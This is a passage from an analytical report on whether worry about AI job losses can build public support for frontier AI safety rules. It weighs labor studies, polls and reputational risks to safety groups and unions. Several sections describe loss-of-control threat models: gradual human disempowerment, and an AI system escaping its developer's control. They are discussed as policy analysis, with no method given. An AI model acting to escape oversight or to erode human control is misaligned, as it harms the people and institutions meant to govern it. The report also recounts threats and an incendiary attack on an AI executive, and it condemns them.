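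The assumption that tax rates stay the same is a big one. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* points out that more inequality can raise federal revenue, because high earners pay higher rates. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* expects a large loss if AI replaces highly paid office workers, and doubts that corporate taxes on AI profits would make up for it. The two are compatible, because the effect on revenue depends on whether AI raises the incomes of lawyers and programmers or replaces them. Congress could also raise taxes on capital, which would protect the budget but make the government depend even less on workers.

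### Is AI replacing workers yet?

Total pay in the United States shows no sign of collapse. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the government collected 3 percent more in withheld taxes from October 2025 through April 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, and collections of income and payroll taxes were still higher than a year earlier through June. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and changes in tax law can affect them. They would reveal mass unemployment but not the troubles of a small profession, especially one like freelance illustration, where clients usually don't withhold tax from workers' pay.

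Studies of particular groups of workers disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction about junior staff, though companies may have stopped hiring young programmers for other reasons. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

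The evidence of losses is better for creative freelancers. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Demirci and colleagues examined job posts in an online labor market. After ChatGPT appeared, weekly posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent compared with posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. The comparison with manual work helps rule out a general slump in freelancing. But fewer posts don't show how much any illustrator lost, and some clients may have taken their work to another website.

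Some freelancers and young office workers have probably lost jobs or commissions to AI, but AI hasn't yet reduced the economy's overall need for human workers. The studies are a poor guide to what comes next because they mostly cover the chatbots and image generators of 2022 to 2025, which could do much less on their own than the agents companies had by late 2026.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, thinks the general need for people will last. It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and advises governments to pay for training rather than redesign the tax system. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both.

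They also include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. If the model is right, rising pay today is no reassurance. But it makes the argument hard to test, because supporters can cite both rising and falling wages as evidence. A better test might be whether people or AI systems do the new work. ITIF's view looks stronger if companies create new occupations and mostly hire people for them, and Kulveit and colleagues' view looks stronger if AI systems fill those occupations from the start.

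### Could votes and redistribution be enough?

Retired people are a counterexample to the idea that people need jobs to have power. In fiscal 2026 the US government spent $1.67 trillion on Social Security and $1.07 trillion on Medicare, according to the Joint Economic Committee. Together that was 37 percent of all federal spending, and most of it went to people who no longer work. They have votes, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits.

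A defender of the intelligence curse argument could answer that retirees live in a country that still depends on workers, who pay for the benefits and expect to claim them one day. A government might be less generous if hardly anyone worked. Still, retirees' success shows that people can keep influence for decades after employers stop needing them, as long as elections work.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a fund that invests its oil income. Drago and Laine explain that it was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already highly democratic did not.

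Autocracies also differ in how well they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and drones to weaken that fear.

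*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with that record. The curse seems to depend heavily on the institutions a country has before the money arrives, so it is more a danger for weak democracies than a prediction about all democracies.

Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply, which is that taxing AI companies and sending everyone a check would give people an income but make them dependent on the state. A worker whose employer cuts her pay can strike or look for another job, but someone who lives on a government payment can do neither if the government cuts it, and has to rely entirely on politicians continuing to need her vote. Redistribution therefore makes people's income depend on democracy, which AI may be weakening too.

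Others think this is manageable. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special corporations for AI agents, argues that governments could tax the corporations' assets and pay the revenue mainly to people who lose their jobs. It accepts that other kinds of disempowerment would need political remedies.

Timing may settle part of the disagreement. The token tax paper argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The same reasoning applies to unions, which can win more while employers still need their members. But Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. That month he had published a paper with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner on how AI could change the federal budget, and its scenarios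 included major, permanent job losses.

### Slow and sudden loss of control need different rules

Even if every step of the argument holds, a gradual loss of human influence is a different danger from an AI system escaping its developer's control in the near future. Such an escape could happen while nearly everyone still has a job. People could also lose influence gradually even if every model passed its safety tests, because the harm would come from systems doing what companies and governments ask.

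*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes job displacement as a step on a path to gradual loss of control. It finds that much of the management of this risk would have to happen after development, by deciding how society uses AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Testing a model before release does little to help with either.

| Measure | Gradual loss of influence | Sudden loss of control |
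|---|---|---|
| Contract clause against replacing workers | Helps while the contract lasts | Almost no effect |
| Taxes on AI income to pay people or subsidize their work | Helps, but makes people depend on the state | Little effect |
| A person must make important decisions | Helps if the person really decides | Helps a little |
| Safety tests and audits before release | Little effect | Could help a great deal |
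| Pause on frontier development, as Sanders proposes | Delays it, though companies can keep adopting existing models | Delays it |

Kulveit and colleagues favor some measures that unions would recognize, such as human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI income to subsidize human work. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that adopt such rules may fall behind countries that don't. They admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

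Drago and Laine want people to build technologies that keep workers economically useful and prevent anyone from monopolizing AI. They don't ask for a general slowdown, and they expect AI to develop more gradually than many safety advocates do. A union could accept their whole diagnosis and decide to demand better tools for its members instead of a pause.

Safety advocates have their own reasons for doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', and identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. Mass layoffs might well interrupt that progress. Voters who lost their jobs could elect governments that restrict AI, possibly long before they lost the power to do so. But if AI progresses fast enough to threaten a sudden loss of control, it may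 do so before gradual disempowerment has got very far.

### "Race to replace"

The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives campaigners' short version of the bridging argument. It warns of a "race to replace" that begins with people such as creators and caregivers, continues to "most jobs and decision-making roles", and leaves ever more power with unaccountable institutions "and their machines". This covers most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It includes both illustrators' worry about being replaced and safety advocates' worry about humans losing control.

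The phrase is useful because the connection it draws may be real, but it also makes two separate fights look like one. The companies racing to build more capable models are mostly not the employers replacing people. California's new workplace laws, for example, protect some jobs but don't limit what developers may train or stop them from using AI to build the next model. A campaign against replacement could therefore win many such laws without affecting frontier development.

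Some writers use the connection between job loss and loss of control to prioritize work itself. Hazra and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* and suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be disruption of "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". They recommend support for displaced workers, royalties for training data and better detection of AI-made content. Creators would welcome these measures, but none would stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

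Labor has adopted the phrase's moral message more readily than its forecast. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed the Declaration with a supplemental statement that calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The statement also repeats the federation's eight priorities, none of which limits frontier models.

The statement also stresses that AI has limitations and doesn't replace the knowledge and hands-on work that many jobs require. That is a good argument for keeping nurses on hospital wards today. But the bridging argument depends on AI that can eventually do nearly everything a nurse does, and a nurse who believes it never will has no reason to think that job losses would lead to humans losing control of AI.

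## Does fear of job loss become support for frontier safety rules?

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press in autumn 2026 that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going. He has both of the fears that a coalition would try to bring together, but that doesn't mean he wants a particular rule. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carried the story, doesn't report whether he would support a law on testing frontier models.

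Polls on AI measure at least four attitudes: worry about jobs, dislike of AI, support for regulation in general, and support for specific frontier rules such as testing before release or a ban on superintelligence. People can hold any of these without the others. An illustrator may be desperate about lost commissions but have no opinion on testing AI models for bioweapon risks, while a retired engineer with no job to lose may want to ban superintelligence.

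Campaigners often don't distinguish between the four. Public Citizen (2026) told lawmakers in an April memo that voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Its first evidence is a Gallup finding that 97 percent of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But in the same survey only 54 percent said the US government should write rules for AI companies, and 53 percent said the companies should write a shared set. The 97 percent therefore includes both people who would let the industry regulate itself and people who would shut it down.

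### What the main polls asked

The AP-NORC poll is one of the better measures of national opinion because it draws on a panel recruited by random sampling rather than on volunteers. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said this of protecting workers.

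The poll shows that both concerns are common, so many people must hold both, but it doesn't show that one leads to the other. It is also limited evidence of a coalition, because people could call both goals important without giving anything up, and "human control" might mean anything from a nurse overruling a hospital's software to a treaty on superintelligence.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, measured support for a policy closer to a frontier rule. Eighty-six percent of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This is a harder test of support than most because the question included a drawback. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

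When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Safety advocates may find a larger audience for warnings about bioweapons and cyberattacks than about rogue AI. Laws such as SB 53 cover both kinds of risk.

People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In March, seven in ten respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said AI would cut jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time, 41 percent of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

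The AFL-CIO's own poll, conducted with the progressive pollster Data for Progress, asked about AI in the workplace. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, the federation's summary, reports that 85 percent agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, 78 percent that workers should share in the profits AI creates, and 72 percent that workers should have a voice in how employers introduce it. The summary gives no sample size, dates or full question wording, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even if accurate, they show support for the federation's workplace agenda but don't measure support for rules on what OpenAI should test before a release.

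### How wording and sponsorship raise the numbers

An advocacy group can get a high number without doing anything dishonest. It only has to choose what people compare its position with.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, and published the results in *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, one statement described AI that serves people without replacing them, with humans in charge, children protected, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and companies accountable for harm. The other described fast progress without heavy rules, where markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first statement by 80 percent to 10.

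A parent who cares only about chatbots and children would pick the first statement, and so would a union electrician who wants more data centers but also wants companies held responsible for harm. No option combined fast development with a few strict rules. It is therefore hard to tell which policies the result supports, though the institute calls it a "clear public mandate".

The institute also asked about the Declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence, and 69 percent agreed with it while 9 percent disagreed. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce high agreement because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement.

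The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that does its own polling, asked about similar ideas in several ways, which makes the effect visible. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its survey of 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels in June. The table combines its results with two from the other polls:

| Poll | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
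| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree: companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show control of it | 82 percent |
| Future of Life Institute | Agree or disagree: prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it | 69 percent |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63 percent |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, or one of three other paces | 30 percent |
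| AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's, or require safety and security standards | 21 percent |

Part of the drop comes from differences in what each question proposes to halt. But in the third and fifth rows, which come from the same survey, support for the ban is 42 points lower when the alternative is mandatory standards rather than no regulation. Many voters apparently want a ban only if the alternative is no regulation. A campaigner for a pause could accurately quote 82 percent, and an opponent could quote 21 percent.

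In the Quinnipiac poll, another 47 percent wanted to slow AI development, bringing the share who favored going slower in some way to 77 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that month that Americans want to slow it but not stop it.

Polls find a general preference for caution regardless of who pays for them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. Neutral pollsters still get different figures depending on small choices, such as which answers they offer. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 71 percent said AI was moving too fast in May 2026, with the answers for too fast, about right and too slow adding up to 100 percent. Pew Research Center's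 *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63 percent in February, when people could also answer "not sure" and 16 percent did. Opinion may have moved in between, but some of YouGov's 71 percent were probably people without a firm view.

An experiment better measures how much safety itself attracts people. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 Americans. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals that varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put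 innovation first, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44.

That preference is clear and was among the strongest in the United States, but it falls far short of an 80-to-10 split. American respondents also had no clear preference between national and international rules, so a treaty with China may not get the same support as domestic safety standards.

### Do people who fear for their jobs want frontier rules?

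A YouGov survey links fear of job loss to pessimism about AI, and an Annenberg survey links pessimism to support for more regulation. YouGov found that 74 percent of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs they or their families depend on were also pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35 percent of those who weren't worried at all. In the Annenberg survey, 83 percent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact.

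Taken together, these findings don't imply that job worry produces support for regulation. Suppose job worry and pessimism have a correlation of 0.4, as do pessimism and support for frontier testing (both figures are invented). The correlation between job worry and support for testing could then be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1. If the two are equal, each must be above about 0.7, and attitudes in surveys are rarely so closely related.

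Worry about jobs also explains only part of the pessimism. The quarter of YouGov's respondents who were very worried about jobs made up a little over a third of the pessimists, and about one pessimist in six wasn't worried about jobs at all. People who worry about jobs don't always reject AI, either. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) cites research by Schiavo, Businaro and Zancanaro in which anxiety about replacement was common but didn't strongly predict whether people accepted AI.

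Lundgren and Tallberg tested the connection more directly by looking at what predicts support for AI regulation within the same group of respondents. Perceived risk predicted support, but occupation didn't. People who expected AI to affect them personally also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation.

The finding on occupation has two possible explanations. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about displacement is so widely shared that it doesn't vary much by occupation. Alternatively, the threat to people's jobs may have little to do with whether they want regulation. The study can't be used to tell which is right, because occupation is a rough measure of fear, and two translators may see their prospects quite differently. The result on personal effects is more encouraging for a coalition, though "personal effects" could also include a child's use of chatbots or a higher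 electricity bill.

Poll results by age fit poorly with the idea that fear of job loss leads people to support frontier safety rules. In the YouGov poll, adults under 30 were more worried about jobs than older people, with 60 percent somewhat or very worried, but they were less likely than people over 65 to say AI was moving too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's poll a month later, only half of voters aged 18 to 34, the smallest share of any age group, preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters.

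That may be changing. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found in August that young adults' concern was still rising, and by late September AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about AI's speed than people over 60. In any case, comparing age groups can mislead, because young people who fear for their jobs might support review more than other young people do, even if young people as a whole support it less.

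Distrust of government could also weaken the link. CBS News reports that two thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, and that these doubters are especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. A worker who expects layoffs and thinks the federal government is useless may not bother to campaign for a testing agency. A union the worker already trusts might help overcome that reluctance.

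One question in the AI Policy Institute's poll tested something close to the coalition's platform. It described a local data center whose AI systems would be subject to safety requirements, protections against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. Forty-seven percent of voters would allow the data center and 38 percent would ban it. When it came with no AI rules, 21 percent would allow it and 57 percent would ban it. Because the question combined safety rules with job protections, the result can't show whether the job protections increased support for the safety rules.

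### Jobs, children or extinction

Seismic, a foundation that works on public engagement with AI risk, has tested which subjects are most likely to move people to act. Its 2025 survey, in which existential risk ranked last, covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

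Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a teenager growing attached to a chatbot than an AI system taking over. The researchers note that search interest in AI regulation stayed close to zero through the famous statements on extinction and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

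They conclude that campaigns about everyday harms can create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. The test supports the claim that these campaigns can create demand for policy, but not that people would demand measures that reduce catastrophic risk. People who searched for AI regulation after reading about a suicide were probably not looking for rules on recursive self-improvement. Similarly, a message about jobs may well get more people to act, but they might act for retraining or a ban on automated managers.

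Seismic also has an interest in the answer, since it favors this kind of campaign and has endorsed the Declaration. Its evidence is from 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could mobilize people even against an existential threat, nuclear war, because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, the incidents with AI agents in summer 2026 may have made loss of control easier to picture than when Seismic ran its test.

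A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, extinction or nothing, then ask whether they support a specific frontier rule with a stated cost. If about 60 percent of those who read nothing supported the rule, researchers would need around 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Academic surveys can be that large, and one would cost little compared with a year of campaigning on the wrong message.

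### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the opposite direction, whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, in response to complaints that it does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

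Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

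The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines instead of no headlines. "Significant" means the effect passed the usual statistical threshold after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction a few would look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
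| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not reported | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more concerned about catastrophe, and in the first study they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter a little less (−0.42). That result narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051) and didn't recur in the larger third study. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people care less about bias,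 misinformation or lost jobs.

Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two as having roughly equal impact if they happened. Participants may not have taken this question literally, since few people would say on reflection that human extinction is about as bad as misinformation.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues from the experiments that one worry sometimes displaces another but generally doesn't. The increase in the first study would fit the stronger claim that worries reinforce each other, but the increase was smaller and no longer significant in the third study.

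Institutions may behave differently from individuals. A legislative committee that spends its only AI hearing on pathogens has no time left for scheduling software, even if every member cares about both. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also measured only the effect of reading five headlines once, so they don't show the effect of years of coverage.

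The result removes one objection to an alliance, since safety advocates can probably talk about extinction to a union audience without making people worry less about losing their jobs. But the experiments don't show that talking about jobs would make the same audience worry more about extinction, and a campaign that starts with jobs depends on that effect.

### What voters do about it

People can express a view to a pollster without acting on it, and they rarely vote on issues that matter little to them. In the five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. AI's salience, meaning its importance to people relative to other issues, is low even though dislike of it is intense. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than Immigration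 and Customs Enforcement, the American deportation agency.

Low salience gives industry money more influence. A senator who knows that most voters want safety standards may still vote against them if she expects nobody to punish her for it and expects a well-funded political committee to punish her for supporting them. Salience may have risen since 2025. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show that they would base their own votes on it.

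Data centers became the prominent AI issue in major races during the 2026 midterm campaign, according to an AP story in Fortune. Voters have concrete complaints about them, and jobs aren't always the main one. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job loss. Thirty-seven percent would support a new data center in their area, but support fell to 23 percent if it raised their energy bill by $5 a month and to 12 percent if the increase was $50.

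These voters may be strong allies against a particular data center. Their support for frontier safety rules is much less certain, because a developer could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power plant. A candidate who promises cheap electricity and union construction jobs could win their votes without taking a position on superintelligence.

Election results alone can't show what voters want from AI policy, since someone who votes for a critic of AI may be voting on inflation or immigration. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people about how they voted, why, and which AI rules they support. A candidate's choice of issues is some evidence of what voters want, because campaigns pay to find out what moves votes, but the campaign may be wrong.

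Voters who want frontier rules also have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump, and AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24 percent. This leaves room for a coalition with members in both parties. But a truck driver with Theusch's worries can't express them just by voting for his usual party, so someone would have to tell him which candidates support which rules.

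## What each side risks in reputation

Theusch will take a union's advice about candidates only if he trusts the union. Safety groups likewise need legislators to trust their experts. An alliance puts some of that trust at risk for both sides, because people may judge a group by its allies.

### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, to turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation", according to its *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. The center said that the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language, and that he had meant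 people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

*dirk's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the center of giving in to a pressure campaign. A commenter guessed that the center wanted to stay respectable enough for big donors, since few groups that openly worry about extinction manage that. Another thought people should say what Sherman had said, but perhaps from a different organization, because such remarks make a lobbying group's work harder.

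A third commenter worried less about the center's image than about listeners who are unwell or prone to violence. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that days later, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to attack the company's offices. Moving Sherman to another organization would have protected the center's reputation, but it wouldn't have changed what those listeners heard.

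The Center for AI Safety later put Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the trading app Robinhood, in charge of public engagement. She is probably less likely to embarrass it in front of legislators, but her background may not reassure a union that distrusts technology companies. The center is also still associated with Sherman. He and at least three people from the center endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so their names appear on the same list as SAG-AFTRA and the AFT.

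### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

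In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said the accused had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years, but had held no role in the group and attended no events. Moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. After the attack, PauseAI banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is routine after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them. Anthony Aguirre also called the attack "utterly indefensible" that day, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

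Some critics blamed the movement's ideas. NonZero Newsletter quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, as saying that when people put such thoughts out there, "they do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even if it doesn't call for violence.

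One case can't settle whether she is right, particularly if the accused was psychotic at the time. Altman has also used similar language. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after the attack, but wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology.

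Transformer reported that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman, while many people outside the field seemed delighted. This gap matters for an alliance. Instagram users joked about the attack, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy found several people on X who called it "justified".

These posts are a poor sample of public opinion, since people who were horrified had less reason to joke online. But the posts suggest that some of the angriest opponents of AI care more about billionaires than about superintelligence. Safety groups that recruit from the wider backlash could be blamed for anger they did not create.

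They can't do much to control it, either. Holly Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. She had expelled the two founders of Stop AI because they wanted protesters to break the law. Stop AI says it also removed both men, in 2025, after what it called provocative statements about violence. But neither group could vet everyone who read its forum.

Campaigns that have nothing to do with extinction can also create an association with violence. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note opposing data centers. If a safety group joined a local campaign against a data center, it could face questions about that incident, and the campaign's other members could be asked about the attack on Altman's home.

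### Borrowed claims and borrowed grievances

A safety group that campaigns alongside opponents of AI in general may also have to defend claims it doesn't believe. Gordon-Levitt has already had to deal with one such claim, about how much water each chatbot query uses. In the HITRECORD conversation, he said the claims circulating online were "just factually wrong", although he does worry about what data centers will do to the environment. The Creators Coalition on AI left the environment off its list of priorities, partly because Kwan thought other organizations knew the subject better. A safety group whose influence depends on expert credibility has even more reason to check such figures before it signs a leaflet that includes them.

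It may also seem insincere. Sherman openly describes other people's concerns as "side roads" to his own, and a union organizer could reasonably ask whether he would keep helping her members once his own concern was addressed. A commenter on Transformer's article objected to including unemployment at all, since "that's not a *safety* problem; it's a governance problem". Someone who agrees should probably tell the union so and offer to help with a whistleblower bill instead of giving a speech about layoffs.

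Outsiders already had reason to wonder about the AI safety field's motives. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders can't easily tell "how much to trust stated motivations", because the field's actions often look like a pursuit of power. Another respondent, Daniel Filan, compared the leading AI companies to oil companies founded by people worried about climate change.

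There is less evidence for the fear of losing access to companies and technical experts. FLI kept the industry out of the New Orleans meeting, yet Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell still endorsed the resulting Declaration. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", although he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full. Academics and some company researchers apparently tolerate a lot of outside campaigning. It is harder to know whether executives still respond to campaigners.

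### What unions and creators could lose

Many safety advocates have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. It supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington, "they think EAs are the devil". Akshyae Singh of The Frame says most people have never heard of EAs. A union president who allies with safety advocates might therefore lose more standing with progressive officials than with her own members.

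Concerns about money are easier for members to understand. A union that works with FLI can expect someone to mention Elon Musk's launch donation and the large cryptocurrency donation that followed. California's state labor federation and Anthropic both supported SB 53, so a member who thinks safety rules protect the biggest companies could cite Anthropic's support. That wouldn't show that the bill was bad, but the federation would have to explain why it wanted the same law as an AI company.

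Individual creators can also become associated with AI safety funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade Research, told a gathering that the field needed more people to explain its findings to the public. Singh's eight-week fellowship trains video creators to do this. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed such efforts as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Creators who take part would be wise to tell viewers who funded their work.

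Criticism from other artists may hurt more. When creators objected that some of the Creators Coalition's founders had AI companies, Gordon-Levitt rejected "purity tests", and both he and Kwan thought that fighting among creators helped the technology companies. That dispute was over a small company that uses only licensed material, so a partnership with a safety group close to Anthropic would probably provoke a bigger dispute. In January 2026 the coalition was run by volunteers and looking for money. If it accepted a large grant from a safety donor, its critics would have another conflict of interest to ask about.

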